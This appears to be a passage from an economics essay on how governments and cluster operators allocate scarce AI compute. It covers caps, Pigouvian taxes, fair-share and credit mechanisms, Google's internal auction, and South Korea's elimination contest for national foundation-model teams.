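A simple alternative is to limit how much compute any one developer may hold. In the extended example, suppose a cap holds A to 40 thousand accelerators, and B and C divide the rest at a common price, getting 36 and 24 thousand. The total value is then 0.45 below the best, compared with 0.10 without a cap. If A's compute instead reduces each rival's value by 1.5 ln x, the same cap narrows the shortfall from 0.13 to 0.03. So a cap makes sense mainly when the largest developer does unusually great harm to its rivals.

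A cap may also fail to keep the market open. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe an auction of four blocks in which nobody may buy more than two. Suppose a developer earns 10 if it has two blocks and one rival, but 4 if it has one block and two rivals. Each leading developer will pay up to 6 to keep a second block, but a third developer will pay only 4 to enter, so the two leading developers buy all four blocks. The authority could prevent this by reserving a block for a third developer.

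More competitors may in turn mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, labs devote 11% of their compute to capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. The two models therefore support consolidation on safety grounds, whereas competition policy usually favours new entrants. But both models largely leave out what customers would pay a monopolist, and each lab in Gan's model brings its own compute instead of sharing a fixed stock.

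Restraining only the leader reduces risk less than a common rule does. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level that would be best for all, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls 27% as much as it would under a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that pace themselves without government help. In their pacing strategy, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits while the follower races to catch up. Gan notes that such restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities, so an authority could help by verifying and publishing each developer's progress.

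### Taxes and shared results

When the stock is fixed, a flat tax per accelerator does not change the allocation, even though a tax equal to the harm is the textbook remedy for an externality. Developers in the example still demand 100 thousand accelerators when price and tax together come to 0.1, so the price falls by the amount of the tax. Similarly, public harm that depends only on total compute may be a reason to hold back some of the stock, but it does not affect who should get the rest.

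A tax changes the allocation only if it reflects differences in harm. If each developer pays a tax of ln x, the combined loss its compute causes its two rivals, a compute price of 0.07 leads to the best allocation. The tax comes to 4.05 for A, 3.35 for B and 2.66 for C. C pays 0.19 in tax per thousand accelerators and A pays 0.07, because a developer's first accelerators do the most harm in this example and they make up a larger share of C's total. C would no doubt object to the higher rate. To set the tax, the authority would have to know the harm in advance or measure it later.

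Developers might also trade accelerators after the authority allocates them. Jehiel and Moldovanu find that when a single item can be resold until a deadline, its final owner doesn't depend on who owned it first, and may not be the best owner unless everyone affected can veto a sale. Externalities are therefore a reason to restrict resale, even though resale helps when developers' needs change.

Sharing results would reduce the harm itself. If every lab in Gan's model publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, each bears the full risk its research adds, and the race slows to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they published. In the example, if sharing turned each loss of 0.5 ln x into a gain of the same size, the best allocation would be 46.2, 30.8 and 23.1 thousand,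 which is more equal than before.

Developers may not willingly share their findings. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models firms that can pool what they learn from deploying their products. In some markets, pooling makes firms buy slightly less capacity at first, because each relies on what the other will learn. In a market limited by capacity, pooling makes them buy more but leaves them worse off, so it does not sustain itself. An authority could require developers to publish their findings as a condition of receiving compute. This would work best on a public cluster, where developers get compute cheaply and the authority can see which experiments they ran.

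## Sharing computers without money

Many cluster operators cannot charge their users. University groups rarely have money for compute, and inside a company a charge only moves money from one department's budget to another's. In *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) group the GPU hours that an institution gives its employees with donated organs and charity food, as resources allocated without money.

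The simplest rule is to give every developer an equal share. In the three-developer example, each developer gets 33.3 thousand accelerators, and the total value is 0.69 below the maximum. When developers bid strategically for proportional shares, the total is only 0.08 below the maximum, but that method requires real payments.

Without payments, it is hard to do better than giving every developer an equal share. If developers only want as much compute as possible, each will report whatever needs get it the most, so a rule that gives developers no reason to lie has to ignore a developer's report when setting that developer's share. Reports can help only if developers differ in more than how badly they want the same accelerators, for example because they need different hardware or need it at different times.

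### Fair shares of several resources

Max-min fairness starts from equal shares and divides what some users don't need among the rest. If A, B and C share 100 thousand accelerators and C can use only 20 thousand, A and B get 40 thousand each. A user gains nothing by asking for more than it can use.

Jobs also need memory, storage and network capacity, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule makes dominant shares as equal as possible.

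In their example, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so its dominant resource is processors. If they run x and y tasks, equal dominant shares require

4x/18 = 3y/9.

The processors run out when x + 3y = 9. The first user therefore runs 3 tasks and the second runs 2, and each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. With half the cluster each, they could have run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.

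An economist might instead give each user half of everything and let them trade at market prices. The first user could then run 4.09 tasks and the second 1.64, with no memory left idle, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 4 gigabytes unused. But the second user could raise its total to 1.80 tasks by falsely claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task. Under dominant resource fairness, it would get 2 tasks with or without the lie. Ghodsi and colleagues show that no user can gain by misstating its needs under dominant resource fairness, and that when n users share the cluster, each gets at least 1/n of some resource. They also note that no rule guaranteeing that share can both avoid waste and ensure that buying more hardware never reduces anyone's allocation.

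The rule assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions, and it ignores what the tasks are worth. When accelerators are the only scarce resource, it again gives equal shares. The authority can give some developers more weight, but it cannot learn the right weights by asking them.

### Padding on real clusters

Users of real clusters also find ways around usage rules. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, so some users added loops that did no useful work. A cloud provider had separate limits for two kinds of task, and when users found one limit too low, they ran tasks of that kind in slots meant for the other.

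Google's cluster manager, Borg, requires teams to buy a quota before they can run important jobs. Google engineers reported in 2015 that many teams bought more than they needed, as insurance against shortages if their products grew. Soviet organisations held on to trucks for much the same reason.

Users sometimes pad their requests for reasons that aren't strategic. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* describes a 2,200-machine cluster at Yahoo where jobs used less than half of the processing power and memory even when the cluster was fully allocated. Users often didn't know how much their jobs would need, so they accepted default settings, guessed high or copied the request from another job that had worked.

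Uncertainty also explains much of the padding in run-time requests on supercomputers. Users have to state a maximum run time, and the scheduler may kill a job that exceeds it. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at seven organisations for *FAIR-Compute*, a study of research computing in the UK, and found that users regularly ask for too much time. *FAIR-Compute* recommends treating this as a permanent feature of the system.

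Users have reason to request more time than they expect to need. Suppose a job is worth 100, is equally likely to need any time from 10 to 20 hours, and is lost if it exceeds the time requested. Within that range, each extra hour requested lowers the chance of losing the job by ten percentage points, a gain of 10. If the longer wait in the queue takes away 0.5 of that gain, the user should request the full 20 hours, although the job needs only 15 on average. A penalty for unused hours would have to exceed 9.5 per hour before the user requested less, and then some jobs would be stopped before they finished. Pausing a job that runs over and letting it finish later would reduce the need to request extra time.

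Most research clusters deduct reserved time from a user's allocation, whether or not the user does useful work with it. DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, cancels unused credits each quarter and reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. This discourages hoarding, but it also gives a project just below the threshold a reason to run useless loops.

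### Simulated queues and self-declared urgency

Zachariadis and colleagues also simulated different scheduling rules, using jobs modelled on those of Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University. The choice of rule hardly mattered on Anvil's actual workload, because the cluster had plenty of spare capacity. Under a heavier artificial load, jobs waited 113 minutes on average when the scheduler took them in order of arrival, and 81 minutes when it ranked them by size. A solver given every job in advance produced an average wait of 84 minutes. It was minimising a different measure of delay, so a simple rule could beat it on average wait. The researchers therefore recommend tuning existing schedulers before replacing them.

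Another simulation gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value:

| Schedule | Jobs finished on time | Average wait (minutes) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 500 | 1,055 | 61% |
| In order of arrival | 341 | 557 | 82% |
| Arrival, with priority for deadlines | 340 | 563 | 82% |
| Arrival, with priority for value | 339 | 562 | 82% |

The three practical rules kept the machines busier and halved the average wait, but they preserved only about two thirds of the scientific value. A cluster can therefore be busy and have short waits without running the most valuable jobs first.

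Zachariadis and colleagues warn that users may exaggerate if a scheduler asks them how urgent their jobs are. They want a pilot that tests both honest and strategic reporting before any cluster relies on self-declared urgency. Their own simulations did not include users who lie about urgency, so the table shows only what a scheduler might gain if users reported honestly. The results under heavy load also come from single runs on artificial workloads, which the researchers used because they could not obtain British job records on workable terms.

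The study's results are encouraging for voluntary pools. When a busy cluster and a mostly idle one shared their jobs, and each job went wherever it would finish soonest, the average wait fell from 128 minutes to 4. Adding a rule to protect the receiving cluster's own users raised the average to 9 minutes, which seems worth accepting if it keeps the owner of the idle cluster in the pool.

Research clusters often ask experts to judge the value of a project instead of relying on the applicant's word. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that a review takes 60 to 100 person-hours. Writing a proposal also takes time, which limits how many people apply, but AI may remove that limit. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes AI research agents that compete for shared compute by submitting proposals to a panel of AI judges. One small call for proposals drew close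 to a hundred, because agents could write them with very little effort. Possible remedies include an application fee and a cap on proposals per lab.

### Google's internal auction

A fixed budget of internal money can also discourage teams from exaggerating their needs, because a team that pays more for one thing has less for everything else. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of this at Google. Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and used them to trade processors, memory and disk space in different clusters, with one another and with the company.

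The auction worked much like Lange's procedure, except that a program responded to each price change for the teams. Each team listed the bundles it would accept, such as the same hardware in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. As prices rose, the program switched the team's bid to whichever bundle was cheapest, and withdrew the bid when every bundle cost more than the team's maximum. Everyone paid the final prices. While bidding was open, teams could see provisional prices and revise their bids.

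Google also used the starting prices to steer demand. Each starting price was the resource's cost multiplied by a factor that rose with use, so crowded clusters started out more expensive. The program capped how much each price could rise in a round. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, all the rounds together took only a few minutes.

Stokely and colleagues show that such an auction always ends if each participant only buys or only sells. It may not end if some do both. Suppose one team has an accelerator in cluster X and wants one in Y, while another has one in Y and wants one in X. Neither will pay anything extra to swap. If X costs 1.1, Y costs 1.0 and prices rise by 0.2 at a time, the first team bids for Y, raising its price to 1.2. X is now cheaper, so the second team bids for X, raising its price to 1.3. The two prices keep rising in turn forever, although the teams could have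 swapped at equal prices. Stokely and colleagues consider such cases contrived and unlikely in practice.

Google held six auctions over several months. Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most of the resources teams sold were in crowded ones. Some large teams sold expensive capacity and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. Central planners would have had to guess how much work moving would take. Teams also learned to predict prices. Over three auctions, the median gap between a winning team's limit and what it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%, although the share of trades that went through varied between 50% and 88%.

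Google's internal auctions are good evidence that an iterative price procedure can work among teams in one company. They are weaker evidence of efficiency, because nobody measured the total value of the allocations, and the higher starting prices in crowded clusters would have moved some teams anyway. Teams also began to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates.

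### Credits over repeated rounds

Google's teams could spend their budgets on many different resources. If there is only one resource and one round, credits achieve nothing. Leftover credits are worthless, so every developer bids its whole budget, and equal budgets lead to equal shares.

Credits become useful when developers need compute at different times. Suppose the three developers take turns having the most valuable project, and each has 10 credits to spend over three quarters. Each developer's value is its multiplier times ln x:

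| Quarter | Multipliers of A, B, C | Credits spent by A, B, C | Accelerators for A, B, C (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 3 | 2, 5, 3 | 20, 50, 30 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 | 30, 20, 50 |

If the developers take prices as given, they reach the best allocation in every quarter without money. But if the multipliers were 5, 3 and 2 every time, each developer would spread its credits evenly and get a third of the compute. Credits can show when a developer needs compute most, but not whether it needs more than its rivals overall.

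Developers also have to foresee their needs. Suppose A spends 5 credits in the first quarter, and then a breakthrough raises its second multiplier from 2 to 5. A has only 5 credits left for two quarters and should spend 3.1 of them in the second quarter. That gets it 28 thousand accelerators, while the best allocation would give it 38 thousand.

Several schemes are designed for demand that changes over time. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) observe that max-min fairness loses some of its good properties when demand varies. In their scheme, users earn credits when others borrow their unused share, and those with the most credits borrow first.

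Suppose three groups are each entitled to 10 accelerators. For three weeks A needs none, so B and C use 15 each. In the fourth week, all three want 20. Weekly max-min fairness ignores the past and gives each of them 10. If Karma guarantees each group only 5 and allocates the rest by credits, A gets 20 and the others get 5 each. Under Karma, no group can gain by overstating its demand. A group that knew everyone's future demand could sometimes gain a limited amount by understating its own, but it could lose if its forecast was wrong. *Stateful DRF*, by Sadok, Campista and Costa, similarly makes dominant resource fairness account for past use, and proves that users still cannot gain by misreporting.

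*Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, by Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, studies users who pool their machines and whose demand changes from round to round. Under the token rule that Zahedi also describes, users cannot gain by lying and get at least half the value they would have had outside the pool, whatever their future demand. In simulations with data from Google clusters, they got at least 98% of that value. Another rule also prevents users from gaining by lying and ensures that nobody loses by joining, but it uses the machines less efficiently.

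Siddhartha Banerjee, Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos designed a pseudo-market, a market that runs on artificial credits, for shared equipment such as telescopes. Each group gets credits in proportion to its fair share and bids in auctions with a minimum price. Suppose three groups each get 100 credits to bid for a cluster over 300 weeks. Only one group can use the cluster each week, and the minimum bid is 2 credits. One group, A, bids 2 in each of the 100 weeks it values most. The other two have 200 credits between them, so they can outbid A in at most 100 weeks. If they cannot tell which weeks A values most, they will outbid it in only about a third of the weeks it wants, and A has enough credits to win 50 of the rest.

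A therefore gets about half the value it would get by choosing its favourite weeks up to its fair share, however the others bid. This result relies on A's value in one week being independent of its value in the next. If its busy weeks came in a predictable run, rivals could save their credits and outbid it in those weeks.

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 US food banks, has used artificial money since 2005. Food banks bid for donated food in daily sealed-bid auctions, according to Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system. The highest bidder pays its bid in "shares", which the network then returns to all the food banks according to need. Prendergast estimated that the change raised the value of the food by about a fifth. The auctions don't guarantee truthful bids, because bidders who pay what they bid should bid less than the food is worth to them. Food banks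 also have to judge what a share will be worth later, but frequent auctions give them plenty of practice.

People seem to cope with credits reasonably well. In an online experiment reported in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Nax and colleagues, 2024), untrained participants had higher combined payoffs with credits than with random allocation. But some users of real systems dislike the uncertainty. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes auctions on two research networks, where the designers let cautious users buy immediately at a premium. It also proposes a tax on saved credits.

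### The cost of truthfulness

Even when developers want different resources, rules without money cannot be both fully truthful and fully efficient. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2010 that with two resources and two participants, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 84.1% of the best total value. Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper reports this result and illustrates the problem using proportional fairness, a rule that maximises the product of the participants' values.

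In their example, two groups share two resources. The whole first resource is worth 1 to each group, and the whole second resource is worth 0.5 to group 1 and 0.25 to group 2. Proportional fairness gives group 1 all of the second resource and a quarter of the first, so each group gets a value of 0.75. If group 1 claims that the second resource is worth only slightly more than 0.25 to it, it still gets all of that resource, plus about 37.5% of the first. Its true value rises to about 0.875, a gain of about 17%.

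A rule called partial allocation removes this incentive to misreport by withholding some of each group's allocation, depending on how much its presence reduces the other's value. In the example, group 1 keeps 60% of its allocation and group 2 keeps 50%, so their values drop to 0.45 and 0.375. Splitting both resources in half would also remove the incentive, and would give them 0.75 and 0.625. Partial allocation does better when participants want different things, because each then reduces the others' value only slightly. It guarantees everyone at least 37% of the value they would get under proportional fairness. As the number of resources grows, no rule that removes the incentive to misreport can guarantee three participants more than two thirds of that value, or a large number of participants much more than half.

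Machine learning can find compromises between discouraging lying and using all the resources. In *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to allocate resources and to withhold some if that discouraged lying. The network reduced the gain from misreporting by more than 80% on average and withheld little. But participants may still gain something by lying, and the guarantee limits that gain only on average. Training the network also requires examples of honest requests, which an authority may not have.

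### Developers with large stakes and other suppliers

These methods suit a public cluster that serves many research groups with small jobs. Allocation rounds are frequent, the groups' needs vary, and few groups would put much effort into gaming the rules. Frontier developers differ in all these respects.

Approximate truthfulness is less reassuring when the stakes are large. If a learned rule cut a possible 17% gain from misreporting by 80%, a developer could still gain 3.4%, or $34 million on compute worth $1 billion. That is enough to pay a large team to study the rule. Developers could also pay one another in cash to stay out of a round.

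There may also be too few rounds, since a large training run can occupy a cluster for a whole quarter, leaving only four rounds a year. In the pseudo-market example, groups had one credit for every three weekly auctions. At that rate, four rounds would give each developer 1.33 credits, too few for even one bid at the minimum price. The authority could lower the minimum, but with so few rounds, a developer could lose its main project of the year by losing one auction at a bad time.

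When developers already rent compute from outside suppliers, the way the authority divides free compute can change their bills without changing which models they train. Suppose all three developers rent accelerators at 0.1 per thousand. If the authority gives one of them another thousand for free, that developer can cancel the same amount of renting and save 0.1. To change what research gets done, the authority would have to give compute to groups that could not otherwise afford it, or attach conditions to its use.

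A legal limit on total compute removes the outside suppliers but makes each allocation matter even more to developers. Frontier developers can also pay, so the main reason for avoiding money does not apply to them. An authority that serves both research groups and frontier developers could reserve some of its compute for the research groups, allocate it with credits, and charge the developers for the rest.

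## How governments have allocated GPUs to competing developers

Since 2025 the South Korean government has lent GPUs to rival AI developers in rounds. After each round it tests their models, drops at least one team, and gives the remaining teams more compute. The developers pay nothing for the GPUs. The Ministry of Science and ICT judges developers by the models they have already trained, so it does not have to trust what they say about their needs.

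The government launched the programme, called the national AI foundation model project, in June 2025. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The project aims to produce a Korean one with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The 95% refers to models released in the previous six months, so the target rises whenever foreign developers improve. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that three evaluations reduce the field to two teams, which keep their support until the end of 2027.

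### Five teams and their GPUs

In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It turned down several others, including Kakao and KT. Support for the five, including training data and GPUs, came to 200 billion won (about $150 million), according to the Korea Times article *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

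SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had also won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project, so the government lent GPUs only to the other three. A supplier that competes with its customers could learn how they use their clusters or give them poor service, much as the Soviet car factories put their own administration first. The ministry has since built up a larger stock. 한 (2026), in *[독파모 2차 발표] '국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다* reports that the ministry spent about 1.46 trillion won in 2025 on 13,136 GPUs, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao installed. The government can use 10,456 of them.

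| Period | State GPUs for each team | Teams dropped at the end |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Loans to LG, Upstage and NC AI; none to SK Telecom or Naver Cloud | Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| To August 2026 | LG 512 B200, Upstage 512 H100, Motif 768 B200, SK Telecom none | Motif |
| To January 2027 | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage 1,000 B200 each | One of the three, in February |
| Rest of 2027 | Two finalists, 1,000 each (planned) | |

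### A disqualification and a vacant place

The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points after reading the teams' technical reports and training logs. Forty-nine experienced users, including startup founders, awarded up to 25 points after trying websites built on the models and judging their usefulness and cost. LG came first in all three parts and scored 90.2 overall, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

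The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for breaking its originality rule, which required teams to train their models from scratch. Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the model can process. The licences allowed this, but Naver Cloud had not reset the encoders' weights and retrained them. The ministry also eliminated NC AI.

The original plan was to drop only one team, but two were eliminated, leaving three. The ministry then announced an extra call, open to the two eliminated teams, the original applicants and other qualified companies. Within three days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao had said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The ministry gave the place to a consortium led by Motif Technologies, a startup that had not been selected the year before. The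 Korea Times' *National AI model project race heats up as consortia expand new AI* describes the consortium's plan for a language model with 300 billion parameters.

### The best benchmark score loses

In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif. The three parts of the evaluation had the same weights as before, but the field was much closer:

| Part | Maximum | Average, January | LG, January | Average, August | Gap between first and last, August |
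|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 68.9 | |

The August figures come from *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). A different team came first in each part, and the ministry did not publish individual totals.

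Motif's elimination was controversial because its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international ranking that combines several tests. It scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry noted this was the highest score of any model outside the United States and China. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif had done somewhat worse on usability.

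The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes Motif's formal objection, which complained that the scoring formula had reduced its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points. Dividing every index score by four has this effect. If the ministry had instead given the leader all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif's lead over LG would have been 8.5 points. Motif cannot have lost more than 7.4 points to LG on the expert and user scores combined, so it would have beaten LG unless LG had outscored it by more than about one point on the other benchmarks. The choice of scale may therefore have decided who got the next 1,000 GPUs.

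Motif also asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing, since a familiar brand might have influenced them. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the participating companies and published them. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) concludes that the user scores decided the result, but Ryu said that no single part was decisive, and that the votes of a new 185-member public panel had not affected which teams advanced, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Motif said it was not trying to rejoin the competition, and in October the same three teams were still competing.

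Each team, including SK Telecom's, now has 1,000 B200s. The ministry values this at about 40 billion won per team for six months, which works out to roughly 9,100 won per GPU-hour (just under $7). The 3,000 chips are more than a third of the B200s the government can use. Until recently, that stock served universities, research institutes and companies.

### Scores in place of requests

In the contest, a team cannot get more than 1,000 GPUs by claiming to need 2,000. It can still benefit from exaggerating in its application, because the ministry chose the initial teams partly for their goals and their promises to let other companies use their models. A team that promises too much faces no penalty as long as it passes the next evaluation.

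However, equal quotas cannot reflect differences in need. A team that could reach the same score with 700 GPUs has no reason to hand back the other 300. The experts could in principle have noticed idle GPUs in the training logs they read in January, but they were looking for evidence of originality and technical skill.

A more basic problem is that a score measures what a team has achieved, whereas the best allocation depends on what it would do with more compute. In the three-developer example, if the authority gives each developer a third of its 100 thousand accelerators and A also owns 90 thousand, A produces far more value than C (24.07 against 7.01) and would easily win a contest. But another thousand accelerators would add less value at A (0.041) than at C (0.060). SK Telecom may be an example, because it passed two evaluations without any state GPUs. Its 1,000 B200s may partly replace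 compute it would have paid for itself.

Scores also depend on which GPUs the ministry allocated earlier. In the first half of 2026, Motif had 768 B200s while Upstage had 512 of the older H100s, so the August results compared teams with different equipment. The third round is fairer in this respect. But if the two finalists each receive 1,000 GPUs for most of 2027 and the third team receives none, the finalists will look much stronger a year later, even if their win in February was narrow and perhaps lucky.

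Dropping a team substantially reduces total value if returns to compute diminish. Suppose the authority in the example stops supporting C and gives A and B 50 thousand accelerators each. If a developer without compute produces nothing, total value falls from 35.07 under equal thirds to 31.30, because A and B together gain 3.24 but the authority loses the 7.01 that C was producing. Elimination makes sense if a competitive model needs more compute than the authority can give every team, or if the authority wants only one or two models in the end, and the ministry seems to believe that both conditions hold.

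Contests have one clear advantage over Soviet-style targets in that they largely avoid the ratchet effect. A Korean team survives by beating its rivals, and the 95% target depends on foreign models, so doing well in one round does not raise a team's own target for the next, and holding back would only make elimination more likely.

### Tuning models for the test

Allocating GPUs by test results gives teams a reason to train for the tests. Suppose two teams are nearly tied for the last remaining spot, and one more evaluation point would raise a team's chance of getting it by ten percentage points. With 40 billion won of GPU time at stake, that point is worth 4 billion won. One more point on the Artificial Analysis index is worth a quarter of that, or 1 billion won, even if the model becomes no more useful.

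Suspicions of such tuning, known as benchmaxing, arose during the second evaluation. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence that any model had systematically memorised answers or been overfitted to the tests. This is reassuring about the cruder methods, but it is weaker evidence that no team focused on the skills in the index at the expense of others, which is harder to detect and not against the rules.

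Korean academics and industry figures suggested remedies in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University wanted a wider range of benchmarks, because teams learn to score well on old ones that are reused. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use foreign indices only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the total, since a heavier weight would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. The index already counted for 25%, so his limit would have changed little in August. He also wanted to assess usability with measures such as response time, running costs and results in real workplaces. These are harder to dispute than a user's impression, but teams could tune for them too.

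The ministry changed the benchmarks between rounds. In January, 13 well-known tests were worth 20 points, the state's own tests 10, and tests of specific targets another 10. In August, the Artificial Analysis index was worth 25 and the state's tests 15. LG, which had led the common benchmarks in January, had the lowest index score of the four teams in August. Changing the tests makes them harder to prepare for, as long as teams don't know the changes in advance. But the ministry negotiates the criteria with the contestants. Choi Dong-won, a ministry official, confirms in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* that it has been discussing the third evaluation with the three remaining teams. Consultation helps the teams accept the result, but each presumably argues for criteria that favor it.

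### Gambles and short deadlines

Elimination also affects how much risk teams take. Suppose a team needs 70 points to survive. A safe plan would give it 68, while a risky new method would give it either 60 or 72 with equal probability. The team should take the risk, even though the risky method has a lower average score of 66, because the safe plan guarantees elimination. A stronger team might have a safe plan worth 75 and a risky one worth either 68 or 90. It should choose the safe plan, even though the risky one has a higher average, because a score of 68 would eliminate it. The contest therefore encourages bold research among the teams least likely to succeed at it. A government that needs only one excellent model might prefer the stronger teams to take the risks.

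The six-month rounds favour quick results. With two places for three teams, an average team has a one-in-three chance of losing its state GPUs in February. That risk lowers the expected value of any training run that will produce useful results only after that date, unless the team can finish the run on its own hardware.

The originality rule also affects how teams use their compute. After Naver Cloud's disqualification, a team that could reuse a free encoder has to train its own, even if the result is no better. The ministry may consider this worth the extra GPU time because it wants Korea to be able to build every part of a model without depending on anyone's licence, but the scores don't show that extra time.

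### Who is willing to come back

The extra call in January offers some evidence about who enters such a contest. Large companies had reason to stay away, because they would have had to take staff off their own products and catch up with three teams that had a head start, and a second defeat would have been embarrassing. Startups had less to lose, and industry sources told The Financial News that chances to use high-performance GPUs at state expense were extremely rare in Korea, so even a team that expected to lose might enter for a few months of access.

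Some made-up figures show how the two cases can differ. At the ministry's valuation, 768 B200s for six months are worth about 31 billion won. Suppose they are worth that much to a startup, but only 10 billion to a large company that already has plenty of GPUs. Entering costs each of them 15 billion in staff time, and each has a 50% chance of being eliminated. Elimination would cost the startup 2 billion in reputation and the large company 20 billion. The startup expects to gain 15 billion even if surviving brings it no other benefit. The large company expects to lose 15 billion, so it will enter only if surviving is worth at least 30 billion to it.

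This need not be bad for the authority, since the companies that enter have the most use for free GPUs. Motif later got the best index score of the four. But the ministry lost some of the country's most experienced developers. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that Ryu later acknowledged the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated.

The same companies were still willing to compete for other state support. In August the ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to provide free AI services to the public, a project that came with 512 B200s in its first year (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026). Motif had teamed up with KT for that contest. In September a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a government project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected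 for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). So they were probably put off by this particular contest, in which they would have started behind.

The ministry's willingness to drop Naver Cloud also suggests that it can resist the soft budget constraint, at least within one programme. But the threat of elimination is weaker if eliminated companies can count on a place in the next programme.

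### The officials' case for competition

Neither expert panels nor elimination contests are known to be incentive compatible. A team's best strategy in the Korean contest, unlike in a VCG auction, depends on how strong its rivals are, what the judges like, and how the ministry turns test results into points. No theorem guarantees that the GPUs will go where they are worth most.

Ryu said officials had known that the contest might stigmatise the losers, but that this was "unavoidable" because resources were scarce and they wanted intense competition to make up for the scarcity. He also pointed out that all four models in the second round made the list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, an American research organisation, and that the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. It isn't clear how much of this progress the contest caused, since the teams also had more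 time and compute and could learn from published research.

Motif was still at least 10 points short of the 95% target. In August the leading foreign models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the ministry calculated that a model needed more than 57 to meet the target. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends changed every three to six months. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* reported that the ministry was already considering putting its money into a single large model.

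### From a contest to a joint venture

In October the ministry announced a separate project to develop a frontier model that can compete with the best in the world. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), of which about 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data. Ryu thought it unrealistic to match the richest American companies but hoped to come close to the leading Chinese open models.

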